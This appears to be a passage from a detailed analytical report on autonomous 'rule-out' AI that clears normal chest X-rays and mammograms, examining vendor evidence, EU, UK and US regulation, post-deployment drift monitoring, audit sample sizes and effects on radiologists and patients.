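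The two parts of the claim are hard to reconcile at this scale. A sensitivity of 99% means the software clears one in 100 abnormal exams. If 80% of the pilot X-rays were normal, the highest share Oxipit has given for primary care, the other 100,000 would have been abnormal, and ChestLink would have cleared about 1,000 of them. The claim would hold only if none of those exams showed a clinically relevant abnormality.

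The number of exams ChestLink cleared raises the same doubt. Fischer reports that Oxipit expected to automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. At 15%, ChestLink would have cleared 75,000 exams in the pilots. If none of them contained a relevant error, the true error rate would be below about 1 in 25,000, by the rule of three. The later Birmingham audit found a clinically significant miss in about 1 in 650 cleared exams. At that rate, 75,000 cleared exams would include about 115 such misses.

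The claim may cover only some of the 500,000 exams, or the pilots may have defined a relevant error very narrowly. The checks may also have overlooked misses, since Oxipit's staff and the hospitals' radiologists were validating reports that the software had already written. Oxipit has not published the pilot data that would show which explanation is right.

Hospital researchers published their main studies of ChestLink only after certification: the Finnish study later in 2022, the Danish study in 2023 and the Birmingham audit in 2024. The Danish researchers measured a sensitivity of 99.1%, which supports the first half of Peksys's claim, but the studies don't support the second half. ChestLink also removed less work than Oxipit had predicted. The Finnish clearance rate, 17.8%, was within the predicted range of 15% to 40%, but the other two were below it.

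### Vara: seven years of monitoring and a study of another use

Vara has said that its certificate of 2 September 2026 is under the Medical Device Regulation, but it has not publicly named the notified body that issued it.

Vara credits the certificate mainly to monitoring. Its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, said that what made the certificate possible "is not the AI model alone", according to the company. Vara has tracked every case its software has handled since clinical use began in Germany in 2019. It used that experience to build ATMON, which monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits.

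Vara also calls PRAIM "an important evidence base" for the certificate. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested a different use. This objection is fair when Vara cites the higher cancer detection rate, which came from helping radiologists with the exams they read. The low cancer rate among exams tagged normal is more relevant, provided these are the same exams that the certificate calls "clearly normal".

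The Next Web makes a weaker criticism about the size of the study, which Vara gives as 461,818 women and the published paper as 463,094. Vara's figure counts only the women the researchers analysed. Leaving out the other 1,276 does seem inconsistent with Vara's description of PRAIM as having no exclusion criteria.

Vara could resolve much of the doubt with data it probably already has. It says its software now handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it tags 57% of them as normal, as it did in PRAIM, that is about 1.7 million tagged exams a year. At PRAIM's rate of about one cancer per 5,800 tagged exams, radiologists would find nearly 300 cancers a year, compared with 45 in the whole of PRAIM. With that many cancers, Vara could report the miss rate separately for dense breasts, for tomosynthesis and for each make of machine. The notified body may have seen such an analysis,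 but screening programmes have not.

### Can monitoring replace a trial?

Vara had already used this argument for an earlier certificate, which let its software act as an independent second reader while one person still read each exam. Vara said then that the regulator had acknowledged its approach of pairing results from a whole population with automatic monitoring. The new certificate is based on the same argument but covers exams that nobody reads.

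A trial tests software at particular sites over a particular period, but screening programmes keep changing. Clinics buy new machines, and several European programmes are extending the age range of the women they invite. Vara argues that these changes can shift even the best model's performance, so it should be judged by how it performs now "rather than how it scored on a fixed dataset". The scores of Google's software shifted at British sites, which supports this argument.

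The objection is that monitoring detects changes from a starting level, but someone must first show that this level is safe. A system that misses 2% of cancers from its first day can keep missing 2% without any change for monitoring to detect. A trial that randomly assigned women to unread or human-read screening could measure the difference, including cancers that appear later.

Vara's seven years of experience also come from a period when people read the exams, which provided a check on whether the software's "normal" was correct. A site that stops reading cleared exams loses that check on them, so the earlier record is not evidence that the monitoring will work equally well without it.

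Vara is right that a trial alone would not be enough, but a trial is still needed. The company says the certificate will make it easier to do prospective research on autonomous systems in live screening. A programme that adopts the system early should therefore treat its first years as the missing trial and have people keep reading at least some of the exams the system clears.

### What the EU AI Act requires

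The EU AI Act classes medical device software as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as both ChestLink and Vara do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its results and stop it.

Article 14 requires people to check every result for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It sets no similar rule for medical images, so a rule-out system can comply while leaving exams unread, provided that people supervise the system as a whole. The difficult part of that supervision is overriding a wrong result, because someone must first discover that the system was wrong to clear an exam.

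The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the start date back a year to 2 August 2028. Vara's press release correctly says that the Act "will require" human oversight, but its chief executive's post on the same day describes the requirement as current.

When the duty takes effect in 2028, it will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 14's effect on ChestLink and Vara therefore depends on whether retraining the software counts as a significant change, and on whether a publicly funded hospital or screening centre counts as a public authority.

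The July regulation also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission is less likely to limit the human oversight requirement than requirements such as risk management, because the Medical Device Regulation has no comparable article on supervising AI.

Leiden's hospital still needs a doctor to validate ChestLink's results because neither the AI Act nor a CE certificate determines who may report an X-ray in a particular country.

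### Britain: a person must evaluate every exposure

British hospitals have tested both ChestLink and red dot, but the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) bar them from letting either issue the only report. The regulations protect patients from unnecessary or badly managed radiation. They give duties to the employer, the referrer who requests the exposure, the practitioner who justifies it and the operator who carries out the practical work. The employer must make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of the result, since an X-ray that nobody evaluates would expose the patient to radiation for no benefit.

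IR(ME)R dates from 2017 and does not mention AI. Authorities bar unread exams because of how they interpret the operator's role. Evaluating the image is one of an operator's tasks, and an operator is a trained person whom the employer has authorised, so software cannot take on the task.

Under the NHS's guidance for developers in England, *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only "appropriately qualified and trained human operators" can be responsible for evaluating images. AI may support their decisions but not replace them. Nash and colleagues likewise conclude that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting and that a human operator must be the final signatory.

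The guidance seems to prevent a hospital from satisfying the rule by having a radiologist sign a whole day's cleared exams without opening them, because the radiologist would have made no decision about any of the patients.

Data protection law adds a second difficulty. Nash and colleagues explain that the UK General Data Protection Regulation lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them, and they expect this to cover a diagnosis. A hospital would then have to tell patients that software may report their X-ray, and would need a way to send the exam to a radiologist if they object. Many patients might object. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey cited in their paper, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

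Nash and colleagues want IR(ME)R amended once professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients have agreed on safety thresholds. The case for change is strongest for patients who wait more than a month for a report, because the rule requires a human to read their exam but does not ensure that this happens promptly. The AI that hospitals may already use has rarely reduced workload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 56% of radiology departments saw no effect on their workload from AI and 37% saw an increase, so at most 7% saw a reduction.

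The college nevertheless describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". It wants regulators to demand more evidence as a tool's autonomy and potential effect on patients increase, so software that clears exams unread should need stronger evidence than software that assists a reader. In Vara's case, however, both uses were in the same European class. The college also wants regulators to review significant updates to a model, and it proposes a national monitoring system, partly because of the worry that vendors are "marking their own homework".

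Nobody has settled who would be liable if autonomous software missed a finding. Proposals range from joint liability between the manufacturer and the hospital to sole liability for the manufacturer.

IR(ME)R does not appear to have changed since Nash and colleagues published their article in April 2026. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which enforces the regulations in England, updated its position on AI on 21 May in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026). Its principles include using AI to enhance human decision-making without replacing it, according to HTN's *CQC progresses regulatory model and assessment frameworks for AI* (2026). The CQC is still developing its new assessment frameworks.

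Wider reform of AI regulation is under way, but it is not moving towards allowing unread exams. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* includes keeping human oversight and human responsibility for clinical judgement. Professional bodies for radiologists, radiographers and medical physicists also agreed that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise" when they responded to a consultation by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*.

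Because Britain requires a person to report every exam, the silent trial by Storey and colleagues and the red dot audit could compare the software's clearances with human readings. Such studies would be harder to run in a country that had already permitted unread exams.

### The United States: alerts are allowed, clearing exams is not

No device appears to be permitted in the United States to report a chest X-ray or screening mammogram as normal without a human read. The FDA has cleared several programs that alert radiologists to urgent findings on chest X-rays, but radiologists still read the exams that trigger no alert. Lunit's US triage software, for example, leaves those exams in the worklist for routine review, which its clearance summary describes as "the current standard of care" (Innolitics). BraveCX, another program, does not remove cases from the reading queue, according to its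 clearance summary (Innolitics).

The same restriction applies to Harrison.ai, which makes the Annalise software that did well at rule-out when Storey and colleagues tested it in Britain. On 3 March 2026 the FDA cleared the company's Annalise Enterprise product as triage and notification software (FDA, 2026).

The FDA does not seem to have published a general position on rule-out devices in radiology. Its scientists helped develop the method for weighing avoided false alarms against missed cancers, so the agency has at least studied how to evaluate such devices. It also has no blanket objection to diagnosis without a clinician, since in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without one.

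IDx-DR went through the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. A rule-out product for X-rays would probably need the same process, or the stricter one for high-risk devices. The 510(k) process would be difficult because the manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and a triage program that leaves every exam for a radiologist has a different purpose from one that clears exams.

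A recent FDA decision also suggests the agency would be sceptical of Vara's argument. In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product. In return, manufacturers would have had to monitor performance after sale and supply only sites whose users could interpret the images without the software.

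On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. Its reasons included the limitations of monitoring after sale, variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also rejected the argument that one clearance proves a manufacturer competent to develop the next device, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

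Harrison.ai's case is only partly comparable to Vara's, because Harrison.ai wanted monitoring to replace the review before sale, while Vara's product went through a notified body's assessment. But Harrison.ai's petition concerned software that assists a person who can read the exam. If the FDA does not consider monitoring an adequate substitute for evidence for such software, it is unlikely to ask for less evidence when nobody reads the exam.

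Some American hospital managers would like to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, said it could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports that he was speaking about mammograms as well as X-rays.

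Authorising a device would not be enough to allow unread mammograms in the United States. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations require a facility to issue a written report on every mammogram and to name in it the physician who interpreted the exam. That physician must have a medical licence and specific training in mammography. An unread mammogram has no such physician, so the facility could not issue a lawful report. The FDA would also have to change its regulations, and Congress might have to change the Act.

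The regulations also require each interpreting physician to read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified, which rule-out could make harder. A doctor who now reads 2,000 in two years would read about 730 if software cleared 64% of them, the rate in Córdoba. No comparable federal law covers chest X-ray reading, so the first autonomous system in American radiology would face fewer legal obstacles there than in breast screening.

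### Where American radiologists stand

The American College of Radiology explicitly opposed autonomous rule-out in 2020. After developers at an FDA workshop suggested ways to authorise autonomous systems, the college and RSNA asked the agency to hold off. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that their request included software that identifies normal exams. The two organisations saw no research-based way to ensure that such software would work equally well at different hospitals.

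Their letter left open the possibility of autonomous AI, but said the FDA was unlikely to be able to assure its safety "without more rigorous testing, surveillance, and other oversight mechanisms", according to RAPS (2020). A joint statement by several radiology societies in January 2024 went a little further and suggested ways to assess whether a tool was suitable for autonomous use, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

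In its 2026 letters to the government, the American College of Radiology still assumes that a qualified person reads the exam. In February it told the health department that AI has shown promise mainly where it supports clinicians and does not replace their judgement. The college defines a qualified user as someone who could do the same work without the AI and can therefore help limit the risk from its errors. No such person is involved when software clears an exam on its own.

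The college's practical proposals deserve attention even though radiologists have an obvious interest in keeping this work, as vendors do in automating it. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the college asked for independent national registries that would compare a product's performance across hospitals, and for public summaries of the monitoring results. It runs such a registry, called Assess-AI. Buyers of ChestLink and Vara currently lack a check on the vendor's own figures, which a registry of this kind would give hospitals.

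Recent American work has gone in other directions. In 2026, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which covers how to introduce, govern and monitor these tools, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The college also takes part in a project in which radiologists evaluate draft reports written by generative AI. These drafts could save more time than automated reports of normal exams because they also cover the abnormal exams that take longest to describe, but a radiologist who signs one still has to look at the image.

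## After go-live: checking exams nobody reads, and the effect on those still read

Almost every known miss rate for rule-out software comes from comparing its results with a human read of the same exams. A hospital that stops reading cleared exams loses that comparison. In the invented hospital, the software cleared 200 of 1,000 chest X-rays, and 4 of those 200 were abnormal. After go-live, radiologists would still read the 800 referred exams and find 204 normal and 596 abnormal. But the hospital wouldn't know that 4 of the cleared exams were abnormal, so it could calculate the clearance rate but not the sensitivity, the specificity or the miss rate.

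Radiology departments normally look for errors with discrepancy audits, in which one radiologist checks another's reports. Nash and colleagues warn that these audits are no longer available when radiologists no longer write the reports. Hospitals have four main substitutes.

### Four ways to find a miss

Radiologists can report a random selection of the cleared exams, as Nash and colleagues suggest. This can reveal a miss within days, even in a patient who feels well, but only if the patient's exam is in the sample and the radiologist sees the finding.

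A human re-read of the exams that AI clears would miss many cancers. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran Transpara 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. It gave 80,483 of them a score of 1 to 7, the range that the software cleared in the Córdoba trial. Of these, 77 were from women with cancer. Two radiologists had found 10 of the cancers at screening, and the other 67 were interval cancers. A re-read no better than the original double reading would have found 10 of the 77, though some of the other 67 were probably not visible at the time.

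The result of an audit also depends on who re-reads the exams. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, a study of more than 400,000 English women, found that two readers agreed less often when one or both had a high recall rate. Readers who recalled many women seemed to differ in which additional women they recalled. An audit should therefore use a panel or a follow-up scan to settle each suspected miss.

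The patient's own doctor can also ask a radiologist to read an exam the AI cleared. If the hospital records each request and its outcome, it will have some data on misses. These requests can reveal a miss within days when a patient gets worse despite a normal report. They will rarely find an early tumour that causes no symptoms, and organised breast screening has no referring doctor to make them. They also can't provide a miss rate, because doctors will ask about the patients who worry them most.

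A third method is to match cleared exams with later CT scans and cancer registries. This covers every cleared patient and takes almost no radiologist time until a match turns up. A CT scan may reveal a missed pneumonia the same day, as it did for the 44-year-old Danish man, but missed cancers take much longer to show up. To count the cancers that English screening had missed, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months, because the screening interval is three years. It also found that local records of interval cancers could be incomplete and had to add cases using national figures. Matching misses illnesses that clear up without another scan. When it finds a cancer, someone still has to look at the old image to judge whether the tumour was visible.

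Incident reports are the weakest of the four. Nash and colleagues consider them insufficient on their own because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause. They are still worth collecting nationally, because one missed tumour behind the heart looks like bad luck to a single hospital, but the same report from five hospitals would point to a weakness in the software.

### How many exams an audit must re-read

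Suppose the software misses a significant finding in 1 of every 1,000 cleared chest X-rays, and an equipment update doubles that rate. The hospital wants at least an 80% chance of noticing the change, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

The smallest random sample that meets both conditions is about 9,100 cleared exams. The hospital would expect about 9 misses in the sample at the old rate and 18 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 15. (These figures treat the number of misses as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events.)

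The table applies this to a hospital that takes 500 chest X-rays a day and clears 100 of them. The last column shows the number of misses the doubling causes while the hospital collects its sample.

| Share of cleared exams re-read | Time to re-read 9,100 | Share of all exams still removed | Additional misses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 months | 0% | 9 |
| 25% | 1 year | 15% | 36 |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 18% | 91 |
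| 5% | 5 years | 19% | 182 |

Whichever row the hospital chooses, the audit finds only about 9 of the additional misses. Re-reading a quarter of the cleared exams seems reasonable for the first year, but even that is slow. The calculation also assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. If they overlook half of the misses, the hospital must re-read twice as many exams. If they wrongly call 1 normal exam in 100 abnormal, they will produce about 91 false misses, which someone will have to separate from the 9 to 18 real ones.

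Large failures are much easier to notice than small ones. A tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 misses per 1,000, would show up after radiologists re-read about 300 exams. That would take a month if they re-read 10% of cleared exams, or three days if they re-read all of them. A hospital could therefore re-read a small sample permanently, and every cleared exam for a few days after any change to its equipment.

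Hospitals could also pool their results. Ten hospitals of this size, each re-reading 10%, would re-read 9,100 exams in three months, although a problem at one hospital might not show in the combined results. Another option is to re-read more of the exams that score just below the threshold, where misses are most common. The sample would still need some of the lowest-scoring exams, because an unusual tumour can get a very low score.

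### When a new machine moves the scores

Equipment changes deserve this attention because several studies have found that software behaves differently on different machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom between January 2023 and February 2024. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software, and several ways of processing the images. One medical physics department's records, kept for 14 years, showed that systems from a single manufacturer were running between two and six software versions at any one time.

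Some of these changes are hard for people to see. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which an update to the image processing made an AI recall several times as many women, though the images looked almost the same. Resetting the threshold brought the recall rate back down.

Something similar happened in the live test of Google's software in London. The researchers set the first threshold using mammograms from about 2016 and started the test in late 2023. After roughly two weeks, the software was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A new threshold lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The likely causes included newer machines, changes in the women screened, and changes in how the radiologists read.

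For rule-out, a shift towards higher scores is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the software clears fewer exams and radiologists read more, while a shift towards lower scores is dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a shift towards lower scores when they ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. They flagged every exam that scored at least 23 out of 100.

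| Machine | Exams flagged | Screen-detected cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 |

The women scanned on the two machines were similar, but the AI's median score for a cancer was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 helped only a little and still left 8 of the 33 cancers unflagged. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need their own threshold and that the AI may have to be switched off on others.

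The thresholds were chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity, so a cautious rule-out system would miss fewer cancers than this. But a clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with the Philips model and kept its old threshold would clear more exams, including more with cancer. A manager watching the workload could mistake this for an improvement.

New versions of the AI can also change the results. Larsen and colleagues compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same Norwegian exams. Among exams scored 1 to 7, cancers that radiologists had found at screening fell from 32 to 10, while interval cancers rose from 61 to 67. An audit based on re-reading would mostly have shown the improvement, and only linkage to a cancer registry would have revealed the extra interval cancers.

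Software can correct some shifts without knowing who has cancer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) describes a method that recalibrates a model's results after a change of scanner, using a limited number of unlabelled exams. But if scores have risen because the patients are sicker, lowering them with any such method would hide disease. Roschewitz describes ways to compare incoming exams with a reference set to find out whether the scanner or the patients changed.

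### ATMON, step by step

ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring, is the system Vara built to deal with such shifts. Vara has described it only in outline:

1. ATMON sets an operating point for each screening site and keeps watching it.
2. It tracks changes in the site's mammography hardware.
3. It checks the health of the system and a set of performance signals every day.
4. It follows the site's cancer detection rate and recall rate.
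5. If the signals move outside defined limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Setting the operating point separately for each site is sensible after the Swiss results, and so is tracking the hardware. But Vara has not published the list of daily signals, their limits, or how long a signal must stay outside them before ATMON reacts. It also hasn't said whether radiologists re-read a sample of the cleared exams. Its website describes quarterly sessions about how radiologists interact with its AI, but these wouldn't cover exams that radiologists never open.

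The last step, a return to full reading, also depends on having enough radiologists. If the software clears 57% of exams, as it would have in the German PRAIM study, this step more than doubles the number of exams they must read. A programme that had cut staff in the meantime would struggle to read the extra exams. Vara also doesn't explain what happens to the exams cleared in the weeks before the alarm. Someone should go back and read them, because the fault may have begun well before ATMON raised the alarm.

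Vara compares its system to an autopilot that handles the long, stable stretches while pilots take over for landing. The comparison makes ATMON look better than it is, because a pilot's instruments show within seconds that the plane is losing height, while a screening programme may not learn for years that it has missed a cancer.

### What shows up in weeks and what takes years

PRAIM's figures give a rough idea of how quickly each signal could reveal a change. Its 12 sites each screened about 1,900 women a month on average. The table shows the estimated number of women one such site would have to screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

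| Signal | Change to notice | Women screened | Time at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance rate | From 57% to 65% | 230 | 4 days |
| Recall rate | A quarter below 37.4 per 1,000 | 2,300 | 5 weeks |
| Cancer detection rate | A tenth below 6.7 per 1,000 | 89,000 | Nearly 4 years |
| Cancers in cleared exams, with all of them re-read | Double the rate of 1 in 5,800 | 93,000 | 4 years |

The two fast signals don't reveal missed cancers. A jump in the clearance rate shows that the scores have changed, which is a good reason to stop and check, but the cause may be harmless. The software could begin to miss one kind of tumour without visibly changing the clearance rate, since cancers make up less than 1% of exams.

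Real monitoring would be slower than the table suggests. Checking a signal every working day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each check, would raise about one false alarm a month, so the alarm limits would have to be wider. The London researchers also saw large week-to-week swings in both the software's and the radiologists' results.

Misses among cleared exams barely change the cancer detection rate, even though that rate seems like the most relevant signal. If those misses doubled, the rate would fall by only about 0.1 per 1,000 women. Noticing that drop would take data from about 4 million women, or 16 months of screening at every German site that uses Vara. Counting interval cancers adds another delay.

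Checking particular groups of women takes longer still. The London researchers estimate that comparing the AI with human readers would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They estimate this would take 10,000 to 15,000 exams, but at the cancer rate in their own live test it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. Their two months of data was far too little.

A screening programme can learn within weeks that something has changed, and re-reading can find individual misses, but it takes years to tell whether the miss rate has risen modestly.

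ATMON appears to have no published validation. Vara's announcements cite none, and The Next Web's account of the certificate mentions none. At RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025, nine months before Vara announced its certificate, the retired chest radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous AI would need highly reliable real-time drift detection, which did not yet exist (Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). He was discussing chest X-rays, and he accepted that AI does well at the narrow task of identifying normal ones.

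Vara could test ATMON without leaving any exam unread, because it offers the system to all its customers, including sites where radiologists still read every exam. At those sites, Vara could record each time ATMON would have stopped autonomous reporting and compare those dates with the cancers that radiologists found in exams tagged as normal. It could also replay machine changes from the past seven years and publish how many ATMON would have detected.

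### Radiologists left with the harder exams

Rule-out also makes disease more common among the exams referred to human readers, and experiments show that this affects how readily people report it.

People miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes it mostly to a change of criterion, meaning how much evidence a person needs before calling an image abnormal. When disease is rare, people need more evidence, so they miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms. They also tend to stop searching sooner. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* gives the low-prevalence effect as one reason readers overlook cancers that are visible on a mammogram in hindsight.

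Removing normal exams should have the opposite effect, with radiologists finding more disease but raising more false alarms. *Hip fracture or not?* tested this kind of change on medical practitioners reading hip X-rays. Experts were more willing to report a fracture when 80% of the images had one than when 20% did. They could tell broken hips from healthy ones equally well in both conditions, so when fractures were common they missed a smaller share of them but raised false alarms on a larger share of healthy hips. People without daily experience of hip fractures were more willing to report one when fractures were rare. If this holds for other exams, rule-out could make experienced radiologists more likely to call an exam abnormal and trainees less likely.

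The change in a real worklist would usually be smaller than in that experiment. In the 2023 Danish study, 72% of all chest X-rays were abnormal, compared with 78% of those that ChestLink referred. In Córdoba, standard reading found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 exams overall and 16.4 per 1,000 among the referred exams. That is a large relative increase, but more than 98% of the referred exams still had no cancer. Radiologists in the trial's AI strategy recalled more women, as the prevalence experiments would predict, but they also had the software's help with each exam, which could equally explain the increase.

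Nash and colleagues are more concerned about calibration, a radiologist's sense of what a normal exam looks like. Radiologists will still read many normal exams, but only those the software flagged as suspicious. A radiologist who no longer sees plainly normal exams may gradually lose confidence in calling anything normal.

The remaining exams may also be more tiring to read. At PRAIM's reading speeds, a radiologist would read about 70 mammograms an hour from a full worklist but only 54 from one without the exams tagged as normal. Nash and colleagues expect more fatigue and a higher risk of error, though they cite no measurements from a department that uses rule-out. They suggest more frequent breaks, mixed worklists and a random allocation of normal exams.

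Trainees have a different problem, because they still have to learn what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues say that confidently calling an X-ray normal is sometimes harder than spotting disease. They propose giving trainees lists of selected normal exams to study, or having them write a second report on exams the AI has cleared.

A random audit sample could serve several of these purposes at once. If a hospital put a quarter of its cleared exams back into the ordinary worklist without marking them, radiologists would keep seeing plainly normal images. They would also read the audit exams without knowing the AI's decision, which makes the check fairer. Trainees could read the same exams, but the audit should rely on the experienced reader's report.

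Adding fake abnormal exams to keep readers alert looks less promising. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tried this in a search task that simulated breast screening. In its second experiment, participants found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, which the researchers judged too high for real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most remedies for the low-prevalence effect failed in laboratory tests, which mostly used baggage X-rays. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did seem to help, but the researchers had not had the chance to try it in radiology.

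### Where the 5% figure comes from

Nash and colleagues support the claim that only 5% of people endorse autonomous AI with a reference to a 2023 journal article, but the poll behind the figure dates from December 2024. The polling company J.L. Partners questioned 1,021 adults in Great Britain for the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). Respondents chose the statement closest to their own view:

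| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| The radiologist examines the scan, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently to examine scans and detect illness, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% who "support the use of AI in radiology in some capacity" are the three groups that chose some form of AI, including the 5%.

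The 5% is weak evidence of what people think about rule-out. Respondents had to pick one favourite, so someone who preferred a doctor's check but would accept an unread normal report counts among the 36%. The statement about independent AI describes software that examines scans and detects illness by itself, and none of the choices described software that reports only normal exams. The question also didn't mention waiting times, which might matter to someone facing a month's delay for a report.

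Even so, the poll suggests real resistance. Of the respondents, 47% believed that AI could already analyse scans in place of a radiologist, so many people who think it capable still want a doctor involved. The poll sampled the general public rather than patients, and people with a long-term illness were warier. Among them, 32% were comfortable with AI in healthcare and 34% were uncomfortable, compared with 41% and 28% of healthy people.

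Surveys of patients have had similar results. *Patient Views on AI in Radiology* describes one in which patients generally supported AI that shortened waiting times, but support was much weaker when no doctor was responsible for what the AI did. Silverberg reports on another, in which patients preferred to give written consent. One of its researchers thought patients might fear that AI would read their scans alone without their approval.

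Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label such reports as AI-generated and to explain who is responsible for the diagnosis and how a patient can get a radiologist's opinion. A label would also help the patient's doctor, who would know that nobody had looked at the image and could ask for a review if the patient did not get better.
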